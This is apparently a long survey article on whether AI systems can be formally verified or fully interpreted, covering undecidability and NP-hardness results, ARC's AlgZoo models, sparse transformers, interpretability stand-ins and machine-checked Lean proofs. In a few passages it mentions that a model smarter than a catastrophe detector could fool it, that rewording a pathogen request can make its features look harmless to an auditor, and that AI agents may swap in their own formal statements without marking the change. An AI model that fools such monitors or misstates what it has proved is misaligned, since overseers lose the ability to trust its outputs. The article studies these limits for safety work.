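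The specification problem is mildest in software security. Engineers can state precisely that a program never reads memory it shouldn't, and there is evidence that proofs of this kind help. In an earlier American military programme, verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, withstood expert attackers' attempts to break into real systems, one of them a helicopter with a crew. ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics, and Ammann still hopes to reach power grids, medical devices and scientific models later. But so far nobody has shown that a general-purpose AI meets the broad kind of guarantee the 2024 paper describes.

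Ammann also expects the specification to matter more as AI gets better at proofs. If machines find the proofs and a small program checks them, people only have to trust the specification and the assumptions, but the checker will not detect mistakes in either.

### Three impossibility results

Some critics go further and argue that logic rules out proofs of safety. They usually start from Rice's theorem of 1953, which states that for any property that depends only on what a program does, and that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

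No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print the word "B". Suppose a checker could. For any program M, we could switch off its printing and add an instruction at the end to print "B". The new program would print "B" exactly when M finishes, so the checker could determine whether any given program finishes. Alan Turing had already proved that no algorithm can do this.

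Rice's theorem assumes that programs may use unlimited time and memory. It also concerns a checker that must answer correctly for every program.

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once, under strict definitions of all three. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people accept its safety as fact. It is generally intelligent if it has some chance of solving any problem that a human can provably solve.

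In the simplest version of the proof, someone writes a program G that asks the system whether G always stops. If the system answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise G stops at once. A safe system can't answer yes, because the answer would be false, so G always stops. Anyone who accepts that the system is safe can prove this in a few lines, but the system can never answer yes. The full proof also covers systems that answer at random, and similar arguments work for planning problems.

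The result is correct but has little to do with danger. Suppose an honest person is asked, "Will you answer 'no' to this question?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so the person has to stay silent, and then any bystander can truthfully say that the answer is no. This doesn't show that honest people are unintelligent. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions may be compatible and still useful. They also define "safety" in terms of true answers, so their result doesn't address the problem of defining harm.

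*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies Rice's theorem to programs that rewrite themselves, using an update rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper's result covers rules whose effect depends only on what the program does, and which make at least one safe program unsafe. It also assumes that a program that never outputs anything is unsafe and stays unsafe after the update. For these rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the program and its successor have the same status, safe or unsafe.

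The paper concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will remain safe after its next update, but this doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers to all inputs except 0. The update therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the current program is safe also knows that the updated one won't be. The only hard part is finding out whether the current program is safe.

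The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose the updated program looks through the old one's endless series of outputs and misbehaves if it ever finds a 1. To predict whether it will misbehave, you have to know whether a 1 ever appears, and no algorithm can work that out for every program.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, since a supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself. A supervisor that only checks proofs avoids this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, however clever the system that found it. The checker will reject some safe systems because they lack a proof, but it won't pass an unsafe one if the specification and the model are right.

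### One pass of a network, and an agent with a memory

Questions about a single pass of a network are decidable despite these theorems, because the network stops after a fixed number of operations and has finitely many possible inputs. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that safety is decidable for any one fixed, finite system, although the check may take far too long. The paper's claim about finite systems is that no single procedure can settle safety across systems of every possible size, but a developer releasing one model doesn't need such a procedure.

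A chatbot is a finite system even when it writes a long answer, because it can read only a limited amount of text at once. Verifiers like α,β-CROWN can return "unknown", so Rice's theorem does not rule them out. Engineers can also design a program so that its safety is easy to prove, which is how they verify software today.

The theorems begin to matter when a network controls an agent whose memory can keep growing. If the network can follow simple rules for reading and writing notes, it can carry out any computation, given enough time. Suppose a user tells such an agent to test the even numbers above 2 in order until it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, and then to send an email. Whether it ever sends the email depends on whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. No general method can answer all questions of this kind.

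Real memory is finite, so the question is again decidable in principle. But a one-terabyte disk has 2^(8 trillion) possible states, far too many to check in practice. A time limit helps more. Whether the agent can send an email within its next ten steps can be settled by checking finitely many cases, as long as someone can list what it might read during those steps.

Nobody can write down the right property for an agent that works in an open environment. The websites, programs and people it deals with are not part of its code, so a proof has to allow for anything they might do or rely on a model of them. This is hard even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program never writes outside its own memory, but would need a description of an unknown fault in someone else's database to prove that the program never sets it off.

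Engineers can avoid much of this by restricting what the agent can do. If it has no means of sending email, a short proof about the surrounding software shows that it never will, whatever the network computes. An agent that must send email needs a finer rule, such as never sending a message that helps someone commit fraud, and nobody knows how to write that rule as a formula.

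## How the difficulty grows with the size of the network

Even when people can state a property exactly, checking it may take too long. Verification programs can settle some claims about a network with 138 million weights, but ARC's researchers have tried and failed to fully explain one with 432 weights. Optimists expect a larger network to need more of the same kind of work. But if each added unit could double the work, no computer would ever be fast enough to check a large network.

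### A logic puzzle inside a network

Unless P = NP, no method can quickly verify every ReLU network. The proof shows that a fast verifier could also be used to quickly solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle. Each puzzle is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", where each variable is either true or false. Solving it means determining whether any choice of values makes every clause true. Nobody knows a method that does this quickly for every puzzle, and if one existed, P would equal NP.

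Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed how to turn any such puzzle into a network. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false:

- "Not a" becomes 1 − a.
- A clause with terms p, q and r becomes 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r). This is 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
- The output is the sum of the clauses.

With the clauses "a or b or c" and "not a or b or not c", setting a to 1 and b and c to 0 makes both clauses equal 1, so the output is 2. If c is also 1, all three terms of the second clause are 0 and the output is 1. With n clauses, the output reaches n exactly when the values solve the puzzle, so a verifier that can determine whether the output ever reaches n can also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

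But a network's inputs can be any real numbers. If every variable is 1/2, the terms of every clause add up to 1.5, so every puzzle would appear to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added a part meant to keep each input close to 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that this part also allows every value in between. They replaced it with ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1. The two ReLUs add up to |x − 1/2|, just as the toy network's hidden units add up to |x1 − x2|.

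Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that the problem is no harder than 3-SAT. If someone correctly guesses which ReLUs are on at an input that violates the property, each ReLU can be replaced by 0 or by its own input. This leaves a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The problem is therefore NP-complete, and its difficulty comes from the ReLUs rather than the number of inputs.

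Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem stays NP-hard even with one hidden layer and one output, and under conditions on the weights that practical networks easily meet. The expanded version of their paper, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves NP-hardness for networks that use only ReLUs.

An input that violates a property is a short proof that the property fails. But if NP differs from coNP, as most theorists believe, some true properties of ReLU networks have no proof of reasonable length in any system of logic, so nobody could find a short one however well they understood the network.

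### Results for transformers

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies whether any text makes a given transformer produce a particular output. The answer depends on the length of the text and the precision of the transformer's arithmetic.

If texts can be any length and the numbers are exact, no algorithm can answer this question for every transformer, even in a simple design whose attention selects only the highest-scoring positions. With a fixed number of bits per number, the question becomes decidable, but some versions are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. If texts can have at most n tokens, the problem is NP-complete when running time is measured against n itself. It is exponentially harder when measured against the number of digits in n, because a limit of 1,000,000 tokens takes only seven digits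 to write.

Transformers are hard to check partly because a very small one can encode complicated rules. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) gives an example of a transformer that accepts only texts listing the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111 in order, with a letter after each number and only certain pairs of consecutive letters allowed. The paper extends this idea to transformers of modest size that can count to 2^(2^N). For N = 10 that is about 10^308, and the shortest text such a transformer accepts can be similarly long, so no tester would ever find it.

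These extreme results require texts of unlimited length. A real language model has a limited context, so the NP-complete case is the relevant one for a single pass of the model. Still, no known method solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly.

### What this means for trained networks

Hardness theorems concern the worst case. They show that no fast method can be right about every network, but not that any particular trained network is hard to analyse. There is no obvious reason why a network that has learned to recognise photographs would contain a difficult logic puzzle.

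Practical experience, including the competition results described earlier, partly supports this. Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced with their proof, can take exponential time in the worst case. But according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), it has shown promise on larger networks because it delays splitting on ReLUs.

Like Rice's theorem, these results don't rule out verifiers that may return "unknown", as Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange say about their undecidability result. They also don't rule out estimates that may be wrong.

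However, nobody has proved that training avoids hard networks. Developers want models that can solve difficult problems, and a model that has learned to check solutions to logic puzzles may contain something close to Katz and colleagues' construction. People can also build hard networks on purpose, such as ARC's example, a model that looks for the factors of RSA-2048.

### How depth multiplies the cases

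A ReLU network is linear across any region of inputs where no ReLU switches on or off, so the whole network is made up of linear pieces. If a proof checks each piece separately, the number of pieces determines how long it takes. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues point out in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) that a network with N hidden units has at most 2^N pieces, one for each combination of units that are on. A network with one input and one hidden layer has at most N + 1 pieces, because each unit can add only one corner to the graph.

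Montúfar and colleagues show that extra layers can greatly increase the number of linear pieces in a network's function, because a layer can fold its input. For example, the function |x| folds the number line at zero, so x and −x land on the same point. Later layers then treat both inputs in the same way.

Suppose each layer computes 1 − |2x − 1|, which takes two ReLUs. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, so its graph has two straight pieces. An identical second layer repeats this rise and fall on each piece, which makes four. After L layers there are 2^L pieces. Ten layers, with 20 ReLUs between them, give 1,024 pieces, while 20 ReLUs in a single layer give at most 21. Fifty layers give about 10^15. With n units in each layer, the number can reach n^L, according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023).

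There can still be a short proof about a network with many pieces. In this example, each layer maps any number from 0 to 1 to a number in the same range, so an input in that range stays in it through all fifty layers. But somebody has to notice this pattern, and in a network without one, checking the pieces may be the only option.

Typical networks have far fewer pieces than the maximum. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, prove that a random network with N units and d inputs has on average at most about N^d/d! pieces, ignoring constants, whatever its depth. They also trained networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the pieces in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near N²/2 and changed little during training. With 60 units, N²/2 is 1,800 pieces, compared with 2^60, or about 10^18, on-off combinations.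 Networks trained to memorise random labels had similar counts.

But the number of inputs is the exponent in this bound. For the aircraft networks in the verification contest, which have 300 units and five inputs, the bound is about 20 billion pieces instead of 10^90. If a network has at least as many inputs as units, the theorem allows all 2^N combinations. Image classifiers can easily have that many inputs, so the theorem may not help with them.

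### AlgZoo and surprise accounting

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny models published in January 2026, provides the clearest measurement of how quickly understanding declines as networks grow. The models have between 8 and 1,408 weights and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

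ARC treats an explanation of such a model as a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy. One test is whether the estimate matches the accuracy measured by sampling. A stricter test, surprise accounting, measures how much of the model's success still looks like a coincidence given the explanation.

An event with a 1 in 2^k chance of happening carries k bits of surprise, so a check that could equally well have gone the other way adds one bit. The total is the surprise from all the checks in the explanation, plus any surprise about the accuracy that remains given the explanation. ARC considers a model fully understood if this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the model. In that case, training accounts for everything the explanation had to take as given.

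A long list of test results does badly by this measure. Suppose a model with two possible answers is right on all 13,000 test inputs. A guess would be right half the time, so each result counts as one bit, for a total of 13,000 bits. If the model has ten 32-bit weights, they can store only 320 bits, so training can't have selected the model with 13,000 bits of precision.

### The ten-weight model

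The smallest model that ARC works through reads two numbers, x1 and then x2, and picks the position of the smaller one. It is a recurrent network, which means that it applies the same weights again for each new number. After each number x, it updates its two hidden units h by the rule

h ← ReLU(W·h + u·x)

W contains four weights and u contains two. Another four weights turn the final hidden units into two logits.

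ARC first rescales the hidden units so that u is (1, −1), which doesn't change any output. A perfect model is then easy to write by hand, with (−1, 1) and (1, −1) as the rows of W. After the model has read both numbers, its hidden units are ReLU(x2 − x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2). These are the same as the toy network's hidden units, and the one that is positive determines the answer.

Training came close to this solution but didn't reach it. The entries of W have the right signs but slightly wrong sizes, so the hidden units don't switch exactly where x1 = x2. As a result, the plane of possible inputs splits into six wedges that meet at the origin. In each wedge, the difference between the two logits is a·x1 − b·x2, where a and b are positive. This difference should be positive exactly when x1 is larger.

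Four of the wedges lie entirely on one side of the line x1 = x2. In those wedges, the model is always right because the correct one of a and b is larger. The other two wedges contain the line, so a and b have to be nearly equal, and they agree to within about 1 part in 2,048.

In each of those two wedges, the model's dividing line is off by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs are standard Gaussians, so every direction from the origin is equally likely. The model's error rate is therefore 2/4,096 divided by 2π, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This calculation takes a handful of operations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match the estimate.

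The explanation's surprise comes from three kinds of check:

- The signs of all ten weights, and whether each entry of W is larger or smaller than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- Which of a and b is larger in each of the first four wedges costs 4 bits.
- The near-equality of a and b in the other two wedges costs about 22 bits, or 11 for each.

The total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but 40 bits is far below the 320 bits that the weights could store.

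### From 32 weights to 432

| Weights | Length of list | Hidden units | Accuracy | Best hand-built model | State of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | full, about 40 bits |
| 32 | 3 | 4 | 98.5% | 99.99% | more or less full |
| 432 | 10 | 16 | 95.3% | 99% (22 hidden units) | partial |

The ten-weight model has only six pieces, so checking each one worked. The 32-weight model has too many pieces for checking them all to count as a good explanation. ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries in the weights to replace several checks with one. Their estimate is roughly as efficient as sampling, but they are less sure that they fully understand this model than the smaller one.

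The 432-weight model applies its 16 hidden units ten times, so there are up to 2^160 on-off combinations. The researchers looked for recognisable parts rather than checking every combination, and found that hidden units 2 and 4 together store the largest number so far. At each step, unit 2 becomes the sum of the two units' old values, and unit 4 becomes the amount by which the new number exceeds that sum, or zero if it doesn't. If the list starts with 3, 5 and 4, the two units go from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0). Their sum, which is the largest number so far, is 3, then 5, then 5.

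Three more units use these two to work out the largest number so far, but two of the three each leave out one particular position. This is useful because if the position left out holds the largest number, the maximum drops to the second-largest. ARC's researchers used this idea to hand-build a model that is 99 per cent accurate.

They could not explain the trained model in the same way. Most of the other 11 units have dense connections, and the researchers couldn't match them to units in the hand-built model. They also haven't dealt with the errors in their approximations, which get larger for the more complicated units, so they can't deduce that the accuracy is 95.3 per cent rather than, say, 90. ARC says that an estimate as good as sampling for most of its larger models would be a major research breakthrough.

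ARC invited others to try, and two readers made some progress. One found that a simple formula, using the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared, closely fits the values of four units. The other, Martin Keane, found that the model becomes 100 per cent accurate if all the inputs except the two largest are set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also worked out that once you know which ReLUs are on at each step, you can combine the remaining steps into one linear operation. Neither reader had used these observations to estimate the accuracy from the weights, which is what ARC had asked for.

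The number of weights doesn't explain why the 432-weight model is so difficult, since Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds for Max-of-K transformers about 19 times larger. Those transformers have a single nonlinear step, whereas the 432-weight model has ten in a row and a messier solution. ARC also asks for a close estimate that takes little compute, which is a different standard from a lower bound.

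AlgZoo shows what a few researchers had managed by early 2026, mostly by hand, so it doesn't show the limit of what AI systems could do. But a language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list. As ARC argues, anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand a network that only finds that number.

### Training networks that are easier to check

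Developers don't have to accept whatever ordinary training produces. They could train a network to be easy to analyse, if the cost is acceptable.

A Lipschitz constraint limits how far a network's output can move when its input changes by a given amount. If the right answer leads by more than the output can move, no small change to the input can alter the answer. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method suits transformers badly. The limits for each layer multiply, so the limit for the whole network is usually far too pessimistic. Many tasks also require attention to switch sharply from one token to another, which a strict constraint prevents. In the experiments the paper cites, training with such a constraint reduces accuracy, and the guarantees cover only very small changes.

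The constraint also measures changes in the lists of numbers that represent words, and small changes in those numbers may not reflect any change in meaning. A language model's answer should sometimes change completely when a user adds the word "not".

### Sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI tried to make the network itself simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

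They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while preserving its ability to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

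The circuit for nested lists shows the practical value of such an account. The model has to decide whether to close one bracket or two, and it measures nesting by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. By studying the weights, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close nested lists incorrectly. When they tried long lists, the full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

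*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, a far larger share than in ordinary models.

A sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. If the total number of weights stays the same, setting more of them to zero makes the model worse at predicting text. Widening the model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ordinary ones. They also trained a sparse model to mirror an existing ordinary one. When they edited the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and carried the change over, the ordinary model's prediction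 changed too. This result is promising, but the experiment used a model with only four layers.

Even in sparse models, circuits quickly become harder to explain. Each circuit took a researcher about a day to interpret. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, with another 1,217 in parts the summary leaves out. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

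Sparsity doesn't remove the worst case either. In Katz and colleagues' construction, each clause contains only three variables, so the network is already sparse. Sparse training may make hard cases less common, but Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by removing parts of the network and didn't prove anything that holds for every input.

### Programs and automata

A more drastic option is to replace the transformer with something that existing tools can check. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language designed to express what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program that recognises properly nested brackets has four rules. Two count the opening and closing brackets so far, and a third checks whether the closing brackets ever outnumber the opening ones. The last rule accepts the text if that never happens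 and the final counts are equal. The text "[]][" has two of each bracket, but the program rejects it because the closing brackets are ahead at the third symbol.

Jiang and colleagues translate these programs into Lustre, a language for control software that already has fast automatic checkers. The checkers can test whether two programs accept the same texts, or whether a program accepts any text at all. No tool can answer these questions for every program, but on each of their benchmarks, finding and verifying a program took at most 300 seconds. Training a transformer on some of the same tasks could take hours.

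However, the method learns programs from examples of texts they should accept or reject, rather than extracting them from a trained transformer. Existing translations work only for certain idealised transformers. A proof about the program is therefore not a proof about a transformer that performs the same task. For instance, the bracket program counts exactly, while Gao and colleagues' transformer uses an average and fails on long lists.

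Agarwal and colleagues want to convert a transformer into a weighted automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that multiplies a running product by a weight each time it moves from one state to another. The probability of a text is the sum of the final products for every path the text can take through the states. Engineers have standard ways to compare and simplify such machines.

The conversion first rewrites attention as a running total that is updated token by token. It then fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, and computes the automaton from the table's main patterns. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens each, the table has about 10^20 entries. The running total also has to be recomputed for each position, because every step depends on the last token. The method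 covers only one layer of attention, and Agarwal and colleagues have not been able to run it on a real transformer.

A better algorithm might avoid the table, but some transformers have no small equivalent formula or automaton. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that every fixed-precision transformer in their model has an equivalent formula in linear temporal logic, which expresses rules such as "every b comes right after an a". The formula can be exponentially larger than the transformer. An equivalent ordinary automaton, which only accepts or rejects texts, can be doubly exponentially larger. These are also worst cases, and a trained transformer might have a much smaller equivalent.

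## Whether people need to understand the result

A complete analysis of a large language model might have to describe every one of its billions of weights. Nobody could read an analysis that long, and researchers disagree about whether that matters.

Most interpretability researchers want an account that people can follow. Gross and colleagues, for example, turn weights into human-interpretable algorithms and derive their proofs from those. For a large model, researchers in this tradition usually settle for a partial account. The post *the endgame for mechanistic interpretability* argues that an explanation only has to identify mechanisms that are enough to explain and control a transformer's behaviour within some scope. It doesn't have to translate the transformer into a single program or be the only correct explanation.

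ARC wants a complete explanation of a trained network but has given up on making it understandable to people, because it expects trained networks to contain mathematical structures far too complex for anyone to understand fully. Only ARC's estimator would use the explanation, for example to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. A separate AI system, the "catastrophe detector", would decide which outputs count as catastrophic. Developers would then search for inputs that make such outputs likely and train the model to behave better on them. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than the detector could fool it, which is a separate problem from estimating the probability.

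The better kind of explanation depends partly on its purpose. For the toy network with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, an estimator might give A's average probability as 0.341, which is enough for someone who only needs the average. The readable account, y = |x1 − x2|, also shows that A becomes the more likely word when the inputs differ by more than 1, and an engineer who wanted to change this would know which weights to adjust.

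### Readable stand-ins

The neurons in a large model's MLPs are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Researchers therefore often train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model, and interpret the imitation instead. When they report that a neuron fires for the Golden Gate Bridge, that neuron often belongs to the imitation. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tests how closely two common kinds of imitation match the original models.

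A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer, and tries to reproduce it from a much longer list of "features":

reconstruction = D · φ(E · h + b) + c

Here h is the model's list, which has 768 numbers in the version of GPT-2 tested. E and D are trained matrices, b and c are trained constants, and φ is ReLU or a similar function. Training penalises active features, so only a few are nonzero for any given token. A transcoder uses the same formula for a harder task, predicting an MLP's output from its input. In both cases, another language model labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it.

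These labels can mislead a safety auditor. In one example from the paper, a request activates features about cultivating a pathogen, and an auditor who reads them would block it. When the request is reworded slightly, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and the same auditor would let it through.

Ladner and Althoff looked for such changes in five model families. They replaced one word with a synonym from the dictionary WordNet, replaced every content word before the point of interest, or had a language model rephrase the sentence. They then compared the 20 strongest features before and after. To score the overlap, they divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two lists. If ten of the 20 stay the same, the score is 10/30, or 0.33. The table gives the averages over all layers.

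| Model | Stand-in | One synonym | All content words | Whole sentence rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | sparse autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2 | transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B | transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 3 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 1B | transcoder | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
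| Llama 3.2 1B | sparse autoencoder | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | transcoder | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | sparse autoencoder | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

A score of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features survived, and 0.13 means about five. An attack shows only that the overlap can fall this far, and some other wording might lower it further.

These scores don't show that the stand-ins are wrong. If a change of wording makes the model compute something different, a perfect stand-in would show different features too. Dictionary synonyms also don't always preserve the meaning of a sentence. A stand-in that always displayed the same harmless features would score a perfect 1, but the auditor would learn nothing from it. The auditor also needs to know whether the stand-in still matches the model after the wording changes.

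### Certifying the gap

The toy network shows how a verifier can answer this. Suppose a stand-in was trained only on inputs where x1 is larger than x2, and it learned a single feature, ReLU(x1 − x2). It matches y exactly on those inputs, but at (0, 1) the network outputs 1 and the stand-in outputs 0, so the largest gap on the unit square is at least 1. Plain interval bounds put y between 0 and 2 and the stand-in between 0 and 1, so the gap is at most 2. The largest gap is therefore between 1 and 2, and its exact value is 1.

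Ladner and Althoff do the same for each layer of a language model. They join the original layer and its stand-in into one network that outputs the difference, and use bound propagation to prove that no entry of the difference exceeds some δ. They repeat this with different values of δ to find the smallest one they can prove, and use attacks to find a lower limit.

They proved a δ below 1 for the sparse autoencoder on GPT-2's first layer. That is not especially small, since changing the words can move the model's own values by about as much. The gap grows so much in later layers that they doubt the features mean much. The gaps found by attack also grow, so loose bounds aren't the only cause.

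Better training helps with part of the problem. When Ladner and Althoff retrained the layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the possible difference, the proven limit on that difference fell by about 90 per cent. The new version was also easier to read because it had an average of about 14 active features, 81 per cent fewer than before. But for only two or three of the top 20 features could they prove that the feature would survive a change of wording.

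Much of this instability probably comes from the model, since GPT-2 changed its next-token prediction for 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. If so, a more faithful stand-in would make an auditor's picture of the model more accurate but no more stable.

Each proof also covers only one layer of the model. The verifier can't follow a set of sentences through all of GPT-2's layers, so Ladner and Althoff ran altered sentences through the model and enclosed the values that reached each layer in a region. Each proof applies only to the values in one such region. To join the proofs, they would have to show that everything leaving one block of layers falls inside the region covered by the proof for the next. At layer 6, the region they used is about five times too small, and the bounds get looser as regions grow. They suggest ways to close this gap but have not yet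 verified a full model.

A readable description can also be convincing but false. Ladner and Althoff cite one study in which sparse autoencoders got similar readability scores whether they were trained on random, untrained networks or on trained ones. They cite another in which two autoencoders trained on the same model and data learned different features. Even a faithful stand-in may have no feature for the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

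### A proof too long to read

Mathematicians now have results that people can trust before they understand them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, the most popular system among mathematicians, a small program called the kernel does this checking. The kernel checks a proof in the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, and whether or not anyone can follow it.

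Formal proofs used to take a lot of work. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour and was about 500,000 lines long. According to Hales, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, and its AI had written the 13 million lines in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. It came with a four-page note and no paper, according to Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct before mathematicians had explained its new ideas, and said they looked forward to those explanations.

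*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker accepted the entire exported proof, about 61.6 gigabytes, in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two terabytes, about 32 times as much. At the same speed, and with enough memory, a computer could check a proof of that size in under two hours. So length alone doesn't make a proof impractical if only a machine will read it.

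Some proofs would be far longer than the model, though, such as one that checked every on-off combination in ARC's 432-weight network. Even an AI prover would have to find a shorter argument, and the hardness theorems suggest that some true claims don't have one.

The Riemann proof supports only part of ARC's position. It shows that people can rely on an argument they haven't read. But they rely on it because a kernel checked every step, and ARC's mechanistic estimates come with no proof for a kernel to check. People could compare an estimate with sampling when the event is common enough to sample, but they would have to trust the estimator for the rare catastrophes that ARC cares about most.

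Machine checking and human understanding can also help each other. In 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for a formal version of a proof he still had doubts about. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify the proof without fully understanding it. AI can shorten proofs too. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model that shortens formal proofs by an average of 87 per cent on one set of problems and 49 per cent on AI-written proofs from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A shorter proof is not always easier to follow, and a proof of 17 million lines would still have more than two million after a cut of 87 per cent.

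### What the theorem says

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement means what they intended. In the Xena blog's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then a^n + b^n ≠ c^n. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

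People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose someone enters the limits of the toy network's inputs in the wrong order, so that the claim covers inputs that are at least 1 and at most 0. No such inputs exist, so "A is never more likely than B" is true of every network, and the kernel will accept a proof.

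Buzzard lists four questions to ask about AI-written Lean code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all of them for the Riemann proof:

- Does the formal statement match the intended one? It does, and experts had already checked it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did.
- Does the code prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? Two independent tools compared the proven theorem with the original and found them identical.
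- Is the proof valid? Several checkers accepted it, including two whose own programs come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem, relative to ordinary set theory.

The first question was unusually easy here. The formal statement is only two lines long, and people had written it well before anyone had a proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced the statement.

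Other statements are much harder to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that all the code did, but a reader who saw only that it had passed Lean's checks could easily have assumed so.

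An AI that writes both the statement and the proof can introduce the same gap. *KAPPA* (2026) tests AI systems that check statistics papers in Lean. It warns that when an AI agent is left to work directly, it chooses its own formal statements, and nothing marks where they differ from those in the paper being checked. Its remedy is to compare every statement with that paper before trying to prove it.

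### Neural networks in Lean

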